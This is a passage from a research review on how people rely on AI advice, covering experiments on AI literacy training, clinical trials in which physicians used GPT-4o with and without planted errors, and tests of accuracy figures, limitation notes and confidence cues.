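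*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) tested AI literacy training in the form of general lessons on how machine learning works. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), the lessons reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but did not change how much weaker performers relied on the model. In an earlier experiment, Chiang and Yin found that a brief session on how a model's accuracy can vary between kinds of data reduced over-reliance on the model when the data were unfamiliar.

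He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tried to correct people's assessments of their own ability. They gave 249 online participants logic puzzles with advice from an AI that was right in two-thirds of cases. Participants solved six puzzles, then four, then another six. For about half the participants, the middle four were a tutorial that showed the correct answer and explained why a wrong choice was wrong. The AI's advice was misleading on two of these four puzzles, so the tutorial also showed participants the AI's mistakes.

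Overall, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or appropriate reliance. The researchers then looked separately at people who had underestimated their own scores on the first six puzzles and those who had overestimated them. The table uses the two reliance measures from the beginning of the report, where 1 is a perfect score.

| People who took the tutorial | Accuracy, before and after | Relative AI reliance, before and after | Relative self-reliance, before and after |
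|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated themselves (37 people) | 73% → 55% | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.72 → 0.30 |
| Overestimated themselves (50 people) | 46% → 51% | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.52 |

The people who underestimated themselves got significantly worse on all three measures. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have made them overconfident, or that they lost faith in the AI after seeing it fail. The gains among people who overestimated themselves did not meet the study's strict standard for significance.

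Luck could also explain this result, however. People who score unusually well on six puzzles are more likely to have underestimated their score, and some of them were lucky. Their next score will tend to fall towards the average with or without a tutorial, while the scores of people who did unusually badly will tend to rise. The average accuracy of all participants was 57%, and both groups moved towards it. The comparison included only people who took the tutorial, so it cannot distinguish harm from luck. The safer conclusion is that the tutorial did not help people overall.

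He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried a more demanding exercise. Their 234 participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from an AI that was right in eight cases out of ten and highlighted the words behind its answer. Most participants then "debugged" the AI on eight further reviews by correcting misleading highlights and judging whether its advice was right, and they received feedback. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to trust the AI.

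After the exercise, the trained participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and their relative AI reliance fell from 0.38 to 0.30. Their relative self-reliance did not improve (0.64 before and 0.61 after), so they followed useful advice less often without getting better at resisting bad advice. But these changes did not differ significantly from those in a group that had not done the exercise, so although the exercise did not help, the evidence that it did harm is weak.

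In the spacecraft simulator, by contrast, experiencing failures during training helped a great deal. One possible reason for the difference is how often each system failed in training. The spacecraft aid missed 2 of 10 faults in training and failed on 3 of 14 in the test, so training gave a reasonably accurate impression of its reliability. The hotel-review AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the debugging exercise but only a fifth of the test reviews. Participants already underestimated it before the exercise, guessing that it was right about six times out of ten, and the exercise gave them more reason to do so.

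The spacecraft students could also check a diagnosis they doubted by looking at the flow rates, while participants who doubted the AI's assessment of a hotel review could only reread the review. Doubt is more useful to people who have another source of information, such as a caseworker who can telephone a family's previous school.

In the earlier example of failure exposure, four of the tool's twenty scores were badly wrong. If the tool is badly wrong in only 2% of real cases, the trainer should tell the caseworkers so, or they may conclude that it is badly wrong a fifth of the time. The trainer should also show what in each of the four files could have revealed the mistake.

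Evaluations of AI literacy training can miss such problems if they rely only on people's own reports of how much they have learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 participants played the role of a language model in training. They then rated their own AI literacy higher on average than 133 others did (55.2 points against 51.4), and some described the exercise as clear and engaging.

### Improving the user's own judgement

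Training can also make people better at the task itself, unlike a written warning. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) tested this with novices learning to diagnose cancer. Those who trained with an AI's input and then had to work without it diagnosed later cases more accurately than those who trained without AI, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. They also seemed to judge the AI's predictions more critically instead of deferring to all of them.

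In a further study, novices received less detailed help from the AI, and only during the first half of practice. They also did better on later unaided cases than novices who had practised without AI. Both groups in each comparison had some training, so the experiments show that AI can improve practice but do not measure how much practice helps compared with no training.

In the earlier example of an agency with 1,000 cases, perfect use of the warning brought the total to 920 correct decisions. If training also raised the expert's accuracy on the 200 weak cases from 80% to 90%, the total would rise to 940, a further gain as large as the one from the warning. However, an experienced caseworker has less to learn than a novice, and the method requires cases with known answers.

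### Training without an agreed right answer

In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) argue that most research on appropriate reliance assumes that a correct answer exists and that what the AI predicts matches what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. These assumptions often fail in social work, criminal justice and health care. In child protection, for example, a tool might predict whether an agency will remove a child from home within two years, while the caseworker has to decide whether the child needs help now.

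They propose a different goal, which they call critical use. A critical user can weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge the model lacks. In the running example, the caseworker might know from the telephone call that a grandmother has moved in to look after the children, which is not in the tool's data. A critical user would recognise that this bears on the score. Evaluating critical use means examining how the person reasoned as well as whether the answers were right.

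Kawakami and colleagues ran a randomised online experiment in which novices screened reports of child maltreatment with an AI's help. The training let participants practise many decisions quickly without risk to any real family. With practice, novices came to disagree with the AI in ways that resembled experienced workers' disagreements with it. Their written explanations showed that they had learned when to rely on the AI's predictions by using the report's narrative, which the AI did not have.

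This is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn to use their additional information without someone grading every answer. But the value of resembling experienced workers depends on how good their judgement is. If they tend to distrust low scores for poor families, novices who learn to disagree in the same way will pick up the same bias. Critical use also doesn't show whether children are safer. An agency can assess it when that information is missing, but would still need to check the results wherever it could, for example by following up families whose cases it had closed.

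Designing training includes deciding what good reasoning looks like. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes involving staff at a child welfare agency in designing training for its screening tool, including the learning goals and how to measure them. Staff know which details in a file matter, knowledge that a supplier usually lacks. But staff may prefer goals they already meet, so an outsider should also have a say.

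### From students and crowd workers to caseworkers

Unlike most studies of real agencies, these experiments assign users to training at random, so if trained users do better than untrained ones, the training is probably the reason. How far the result applies to caseworkers depends on who took part, what they had to do and when the researchers tested them.

Most participants in these studies are crowd workers, people who complete short paid tasks online. Raees and Papangelis list at least 16 studies of reliance that recruited them, and the tasks in their review include recognising handwritten digits, classifying leaves and judging film reviews. Professionals may behave differently. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared crowd workers with tutors on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 75.5% of the crowd workers' answers were wrong on average, compared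 with 66.0% of the tutors'. Experiments with crowd workers may therefore exaggerate over-reliance among experts, although most of the tutors' answers were also wrong.

It is hard to predict whether training would help experts more or less than crowd workers. Experts have more knowledge to check a score against, so learning when to check should help them more. But they may also have firmer habits, which a short lesson may not change.

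Laboratory systems also fail often. The AI gave wrong advice on a third of the logic puzzles and a fifth of the hotel reviews. A caseworker who handles ten reports a week with a tool that is badly wrong in one case in fifty would encounter a serious error about once every five weeks, and might not recognise it. Five weeks gives trust far more time to return than the two hours in the longer spacecraft sessions.

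The two experiments by He and colleagues had enough participants to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one. In Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light experiment, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points between two groups would usually have looked like chance. In the example of 1,000 cases, perfect use of the warning raised accuracy by only 2 points. That gain could mean many better decisions each year across a large agency, but researchers running an experiment of this size would probably conclude that the warning had no effect.

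The biggest gap is evidence on how long the effects of training last. All the experiments described here that compared a trained group with an untrained one tested people within hours or days of the training, while the caseworker in the running example took a half-day course some months ago. An agency could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Three and six months after a course, it could ask trained caseworkers, and colleagues still waiting for the course, to assess a set of old files in which some scores were known to be wrong. If the trained group no longer caught more of those errors than the untrained group, the agency would know that it needed to repeat the exercise, and roughly how often.

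## Trials with physicians trained to use language models

Two randomised trials in Pakistan resemble the caseworker's situation more closely than most laboratory experiments do, because the participants were licensed physicians making diagnoses. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, the AI systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), led both trials.

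### What the course taught

The first trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists three training subjects: how to use ChatGPT-4o, how to word requests so that it gives useful answers ("prompt engineering"), and how to evaluate its output. According to LUMS, the physicians also learned to recognise when the AI was wrong. The second trial required hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation, according to its registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (MedPath).

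The course therefore combined AI literacy training with onboarding to one product, and it was several times as long as the caseworker's half-day of training. None of these descriptions mentions practice on cases where the model had misled a doctor, so the physicians may have had little of the exposure to failures that helped in the spacecraft simulator.

### Diagnosis with and without the model

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 60 physicians to two groups after the course, and 58 completed the trial. One group could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The other could not use language models but could use anything else, such as the medical database PubMed or Google without its AI summaries, according to Veeva's copy of the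 trial registration, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*.

Each physician had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient). Experts graded their possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps. Physicians with the model scored 71.4% on average, and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups spent about the same amount of time on each case.

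Physicians who used GPT-4o improved a great deal but did not reach complementarity, since GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than they did. LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, so they did have something to add. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed.

### Diagnosis with planted errors

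The second trial tested what happens when the model's advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians six vignettes each. Half the physicians could consult GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. According to MedPath, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

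Physicians could ignore the recommendations, and about 70% in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The final diagnosis counted most, with 18 points for the best answer and 9 for a reasonable alternative, compared with 1 for each plausible diagnosis on the initial list.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
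|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

The 14-point drop is an average over all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. If the roughly 30% who did not consult the model were also unaffected, the drop in those cases among those who did was about 40 points.

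However, the comparison group had good advice rather than none. A physician who spotted a planted error and diagnosed the patient unaided would still tend to score lower than one who had received useful help. In the first trial, access to the model raised scores by 27.5 points, almost exactly the estimated drop in the faulty cases. On these figures alone, wrong advice might have been no worse than no advice. This is only a possibility, since the trials may have used different vignettes. The second trial's results cannot rule it out, because every physician in that trial was offered recommendations.

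Studies that include an unaided comparison suggest that wrong AI advice reduces diagnostic accuracy. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 medical students and found that those who saw misleading AI explanations were less accurate than those who saw none, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

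### No untrained comparison group

Neither trial measured the effect of the course, because every participant in both had taken it. The first randomly assigned access to the model, and the second randomly assigned errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, correctly concludes that the second trial shows training did not prevent the harm in this group, but does not show that training is ineffective. Without the course, the 14-point drop might have been larger or the same, or it might have been smaller if the course made physicians more comfortable relying on the model.

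The report of the first trial concludes that the results underscore the critical need for AI education, and LUMS similarly calls training in critical evaluation essential. Both may be right, but the trial compared trained physicians who had a language model with trained physicians who did not, so it could not show whether training helps. The second trial does not support dropping training either.

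The trials are more informative about what trained physicians still find difficult. In the first, the physicians would have scored higher on average by adopting the model's answers. In the second, physicians who were offered some wrong answers did worse, apparently because they accepted too many of the wrong ones. If the two groups were similar, their main problem was telling good advice from bad, which Berger and colleagues also found in their much larger set of judgements.

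### Results without the course

Similar trials without such a course offer one way to estimate its effect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues had 50 American physicians diagnose vignettes with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One proposed explanation was that the physicians lacked skill in prompting, which the Pakistani course covered. The course may therefore explain why the gain was 27.5 points in the Pakistani trial and 2 points in this one, but the comparison alone does not establish that.

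The physicians in Pakistan also had much more room to improve, since they scored 42.6% without the model. In both trials the model alone outscored unaided physicians, so a fairer comparison is how much of that gap physicians closed by using the model. They closed about 71% of it in Pakistan (28.8 of 40.3 points) and about 11% in the American trial (2 of 18 points). The lower starting score therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, and the course may well have helped. But the trials also had different models and different physicians, and either could explain some of the difference.

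Better software can close much of the gap too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians the same vignettes that Goh and colleagues had used, along with a customised version of GPT-4. After the physician and the AI had each assessed the patient, the system listed where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, so the first arrangement closed about two-thirds of the gap and the second about half.

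Other evidence also suggests that gains are larger when starting scores are low. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. According to AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas*, the gains in the first Pakistani trial were largest among less experienced doctors and those who rarely used language models. The article presents this as a sign that training is valuable. An equally plausible explanation is that these doctors had the most to gain from the model's medical knowledge.

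A hospital should also not expect a 27-point gain on written cases to bring a similar improvement in patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly gave some of 103 clinical officers in Kenya help from a language model and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Failure was rare, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

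### Whether the drop is automation bias

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the interpretation of the second trial. They argue that wrong information from any source harms diagnostic reasoning, so the drop was not necessarily caused by automation bias.

Qazi and colleagues' trial had only one source of wrong advice, so it cannot show that physicians trusted the model more than they would have trusted a person. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

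Following wrong advice also does not prove that a physician gave it too much weight. GPT-4o alone had scored about 40 points higher than unaided physicians in the first trial, so physicians had good reason to rely on it. The researchers then made it wrong in half the cases, which the physicians could not have expected. But if the errors were ones that trained doctors should identify, a physician who compared the recommendation with the patient's symptoms had a fair chance of catching them.

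The objection is therefore a sound criticism of the label, but it doesn't solve the safety problem. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off because a colleague could have made the same mistake. A model can also repeat its mistake to every doctor who asks about a similar patient, while a mistaken colleague usually misleads only a few.

The objection matters most for what physicians are taught. If they are too easily swayed by advice in general, lessons about how language models fail address only part of the problem. Sánchez suggests teaching physicians to list their own diagnoses before they consult the system, but acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the effect. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who gave their own diagnosis first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's first, and scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the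 AI in that trial was usually right, and the order might matter more when it is wrong.

Physicians can also be taught to check the evidence behind an answer, but this check can mislead them too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

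The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so some of this difference may come from the questions themselves. But the difference suggests that a rule such as "check the citations" protects a physician only if they can tell whether a citation supports the answer.

### Medical experience as protection

Medical experience offers some protection against wrong advice. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes in detail. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers also wrote suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

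| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop was about 60 points for the least experienced group and 37 for the most experienced, who still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the misleading cases. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those from systems that clinics use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how many errors experts would make at work.

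Other studies found effects in the same direction, but their size varied widely. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article from Columbia DBMI, reports that experienced physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong AI advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more.

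*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the starkest contrast, in clinicians with no formal education in AI. When the AI was wrong, medical trainees were right 0% of the time and qualified clinicians 66.7%. However, the published percentages imply that these figures come from only four decisions by trainees and six by qualified clinicians.

A senior radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion probably does so because they have seen thousands of mammograms and have their own opinion about the current one. A course on language models cannot supply that experience. The Pakistani course taught physicians to question the model's answer, but did not aim to make them better at finding the right answer without it.

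Experience also gives limited protection when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Their median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had failed to flag fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Training in how to evaluate a model's output is of little use against such omission errors, because there is no output to evaluate.

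### A trial that would measure the effect of training

No trial published by December 2026 seems to have compared physicians who had taken such a course with physicians who had not. Sánchez, who searched four databases in July and August, calls Qazi and colleagues' study the only trial to test trained physicians, but the review is not exhaustive and misses the first Pakistani trial. Other recent studies varied something other than training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of accuracy cues by Qazi's group, again recruited only trained physicians. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot with medical students, included a lecture on the AI's limitations as part of the exercise.

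A trial that settled the question would randomly assign both the course and the quality of the advice, which gives four groups: trained or untrained, with correct or faulty advice. The effect of the course on vulnerability is then:

> (untrained score with correct advice − untrained score with faulty advice) − (trained score with correct advice − trained score with faulty advice)

The table shows three possible results of such a trial. The trained physicians' scores are rounded from the second Pakistani trial, and the untrained physicians' scores are invented.

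| Untrained, correct advice | Untrained, faulty advice | Trained, correct advice | Trained, faulty advice | Effect of the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 61% | 85% | 73% | Halves the drop, from 24 points to 12 |
| 85% | 73% | 85% | 73% | None |
| 92% | 78% | 85% | 73% | Reduces the drop from 14 points to 12, but lowers both scores |

All three rows are compatible with what Qazi and colleagues found. In the last row, the course makes physicians less dependent on the model and worse at diagnosis, so researchers would have to report all four scores as well as the drop.

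The trial would need more physicians than either of the Pakistani trials had. If its scores varied as much as those in the second Pakistani trial, 88 physicians would give an 80% chance of detecting the course's effect only if the course removed more than 11 of the 14 points. About 240 would be enough to detect a halving of the drop. Recruiting that many is feasible. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which compared three ways of presenting AI advice, recruited 247 physicians in less than two months. However, its participants did not have to take a course, and teaching 120 physicians for 20 hours each would take 2,400 hours of their time.

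The sepsis trial also withheld the AI's advice on one randomly chosen case per physician. A trial of training that did the same could separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of good advice. Researchers could answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu by attributing some of the wrong advice to a colleague. They could also give the untrained group an equally long course on diagnosis without AI, which would show whether 20 hours of training on language models protects patients better than the same amount of training in diagnosis.

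## Experiments on telling users where a system fails

A written warning costs far less than 20 hours of teaching and is easier to test, because a researcher can show it to half the participants and keep everything else the same. Most experiments have used something shorter than the caseworker's two-page document, such as a single percentage, a one-line note or a coloured light beside the AI's answer.

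### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

An early experiment suggests that a limitation statement explaining why a system errs could make users rely on it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve that trust.

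The warning on the caseworker's intranet includes an explanation of this kind: scores are unreliable for families who moved recently because the agency has few records on them. A caseworker who reads it may start to watch for such families, but may also conclude that the tool's mistakes have a known cause and that its other scores must be sound. That conclusion is helpful if the other scores are accurate, since users often reject too much good advice, but dangerous if the tool has undiscovered weaknesses. A warning that gives a reason should therefore also give the error rate for the remaining cases.

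### Stating how accurate the system is

The simplest thing to tell users is how often the system is right. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this on 1,994 crowd workers, who predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of daters. The model's answers were identical in every group, so any difference in reliance came from the stated figure.

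People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. A stated accuracy of 60% made no significant difference compared with giving no figure. If this holds elsewhere, a high accuracy figure on the first page of a document makes readers less critical, while a low one may not make them more careful than giving no figure would.

Halfway through the 40 predictions, a screen showed participants their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated figure explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, but only 1.4% afterwards. Two further experiments varied what people saw on that screen.

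| Participants | Stated accuracy | Accuracy on the feedback screen | Did the stated figure still affect reliance afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | No significant effect |
| 757 (same experiment) | 60% or 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at all three levels |

The results in the second and last rows seem to conflict for a model with an observed accuracy of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% was too small to show an effect with that number of people, while the gap between 50% and 90% was large enough.

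Experience therefore weakens the influence of a stated figure only if people get to see how the system performs. Caseworkers don't get a feedback screen after 20 families. In child protection the right answer often never emerges, so the supplier's figure could go on shaping their reliance on the system for years.

When Yin and colleagues explored how individuals had changed their behaviour, people seemed to compare the model's score with their own. They tended to trust the model more if it had done better than they had, except when it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. This comparison is sensible, but a document that gives only the AI's error rate leaves out the user's own, which the comparison also requires. An overall percentage also applies equally to every prediction, so it cannot help a user choose which ones to reject.

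### Notes on the cases where the AI is weak

A limitation statement is supposed to help with that choice. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) is the most direct test. It divided 225 crowd workers among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI's answers, and 25 had those answers with notes on certain cases.

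Each person judged 30 cases. The AI's answers were scripted, so the researchers could fix exactly how often it was wrong.

| Cases | Number | AI's accuracy | Note shown to the third group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 20 | 95% | No |
| First weak group | 5 | 40% | Yes |
| Second weak group | 5 | 20% | Yes |

For hotel reviews, the weak groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For satellite images, they were clouds and glaciers, and meadows and golf courses. For birds, they were two species of wren and two of woodpecker. The notes were short sentences telling users, for example, that the model was 20% accurate for this type of case or confused these two classes 80% of the time.

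Everyone who used the AI had first read that it was 90% accurate. The difference between the second and third groups therefore shows the effect of adding notes on the AI's weak cases to a general accuracy figure. An agency faces a similar question when it decides how much detail to give its staff.

| Task | AI with notes, compared with no AI | AI with notes, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
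| Hotel reviews | About 14 points higher (95% CI 6 to 22) | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | About 8 points higher (95% CI 0 to 16) | No significant difference |

The experiment provides at best weak evidence that the notes help. In two tasks, people with the AI and the notes did significantly better than people working alone, while people with only the AI did not. But the last column, which isolates the effect of the notes by comparing the two groups that had the AI, shows no significant difference in overall accuracy in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of five points.

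The satellite task had little room for improvement. People working alone were right about 90% of the time, while the AI was right on 22 of the 30 cases (73%). Participants also caught the AI's mistakes without being prompted.

#### Where the gains came from

The note's clearest success was with woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse on them than people working alone, because they trusted an answer that was usually wrong. People who also saw the note did significantly better than those who saw only the answer. But woodpeckers were the only one of the six weak groups where the note restored accuracy lost to the AI's answer. Withholding that answer would presumably have worked as well, since people could already tell the birds apart.

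For hotel reviews, the notes made no significant difference in either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that readers knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. In principle, they could have worked this out from the notes, because a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's answer on all ten noted reviews would have got seven right instead of three. People evidently did not use the number this way. A note that read "the opposite answer is usually correct" might have worked better, and would be easy to test.

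Cabrera and colleagues attribute part of the gain to cases without a note, where the AI was right 95% of the time. They suggest that users relied on the AI more in these cases because they saw that its mistakes were confined to a few recognisable groups. For the main group of hotel reviews, people with only the AI did about 13 points better than people working alone, and people who also had notes did about 20 points better than people working alone. The difference between the two groups with the AI was not significant, so this explanation remains an interpretation.

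This interpretation is plausible because Dzindolet and colleagues had found the same reaction to an explanation. It would also mean that warning people about some cases need not make them cautious about all the others, which was one of the dangers in the accuracy formula. The benefit depends on the notes being complete. If the AI had been weak on a third group that the researchers had not marked, extra confidence in unmarked cases would have led people to accept more of its mistakes in that group.

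#### From the experiment to an agency

Participants saw the notes on screen alongside the relevant cases, as caseworkers would see the warning suggested earlier. The experiment gives little reason to think that reading a document months earlier would help as much.

Weak cases were also unusually common, making up a third of the total. An AI that is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 30% of weak ones would reach the advertised 90% accuracy only if about one case in 13 were weak. At that rate, the same improvement on weak cases would raise overall accuracy by less than a quarter as much.

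People seem to have needed some practice with the notes, even when the notes were on the screen. Among people who had them, accuracy rose over the session by about 0.6 points per hotel review and 0.3 points per bird. On hotel reviews, they started at the same accuracy as people who had only the AI. Cabrera and colleagues treat these trends as exploratory, but the trends are consistent with the surveillance game, in which some readers of a six-page document needed a round or two before they could use it.

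People with notes did not rate the AI as significantly less helpful or trustworthy than people without notes did, and they were no less willing to use it again. This may reassure organisations that worry the notes would discourage staff from using the AI.

### A signal on each case

A note about a group still leaves the user to decide about the individual case. The researchers who ran the Pakistani trials with trained physicians went further in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which they posted in June 2026. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. As in the earlier trial with planted errors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant mistakes.

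Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues. One was a general figure, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The other was a numerical rating and a traffic light for the particular recommendation. The trial's registration explains how the researchers planned to produce the traffic light:

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each give a rating of how confident they are in the recommendation.
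2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. It compares the average with ChatGPT's general accuracy. The light is red if the average is lower, orange if it is equal or higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose the general accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 70%, 80% and 90% average 80%, so the light is red. Ratings of 90%, 95% and 100% average 95%, so the light is orange. A single rating of 99% prevents a green light.

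Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, the same mix of correct and faulty advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. If the two trials are comparable, the cues offset about half of that drop. But the confidence interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small.

#### Which cue worked

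Every physician in the second group received both cues, so the trial cannot show whether the general figure contributed anything. The figure was the same percentage for all six cases, so it could not distinguish the three faulty recommendations from the three sound ones. But it could still have improved decisions by making physicians more suspicious of all the advice, since half of it was wrong. Separating the effects of the general figure and the traffic light would take four groups: one with neither cue, one for each cue alone and one with both.

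The score is also an average over six cases, three of which had faulty recommendations. If the cues helped only with those three, the gain on them was about 15 points. It may have been larger if an orange or red light also made physicians doubt sound recommendations and so lowered their scores on the other three.

The traffic light also differs from a limitation statement in that it gives a second opinion on the recommendation, rather than reporting weaknesses the supplier already knows about. Physicians may therefore have done better because they received more medical information, not because they became more alert to automation bias.

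#### Real errors and rarer errors

GPT-5.1 produced the advice and was also one of the three models that rated it. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had introduced the errors themselves, and GPT-5.1 could rate an answer low if it would not have produced that answer itself. A model may be much more confident in its own genuine mistakes. The two other models offer some protection, but only if they don't make the same mistake. The traffic light may therefore detect planted errors better than real ones.

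Errors are also much rarer in a system worth using. In a made-up example, the light turns red for 80% of faulty recommendations and 20% of sound ones.

| Share of advice that is faulty | Red lights per 100 cases | Red lights that mark faulty advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| 10% | 26 | 8 (31%) |

With the rarer errors, about seven in ten red lights would be false alarms. Physicians who noticed this might start to ignore red. Cabrera and colleagues argue for showing few notes, citing research on "alert fatigue", in which people come to ignore messages that appear constantly. Users can also trust green too much, since the light is itself automated advice. A hospital that installed such a light would need to know how often green appears next to a wrong answer.

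### General disclaimers on chatbots

Most chatbot users see a fixed warning that the product can make mistakes, which is less specific than a coloured light. Kıyak and colleagues tested ChatGPT's version in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. For half the students, the feedback included a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

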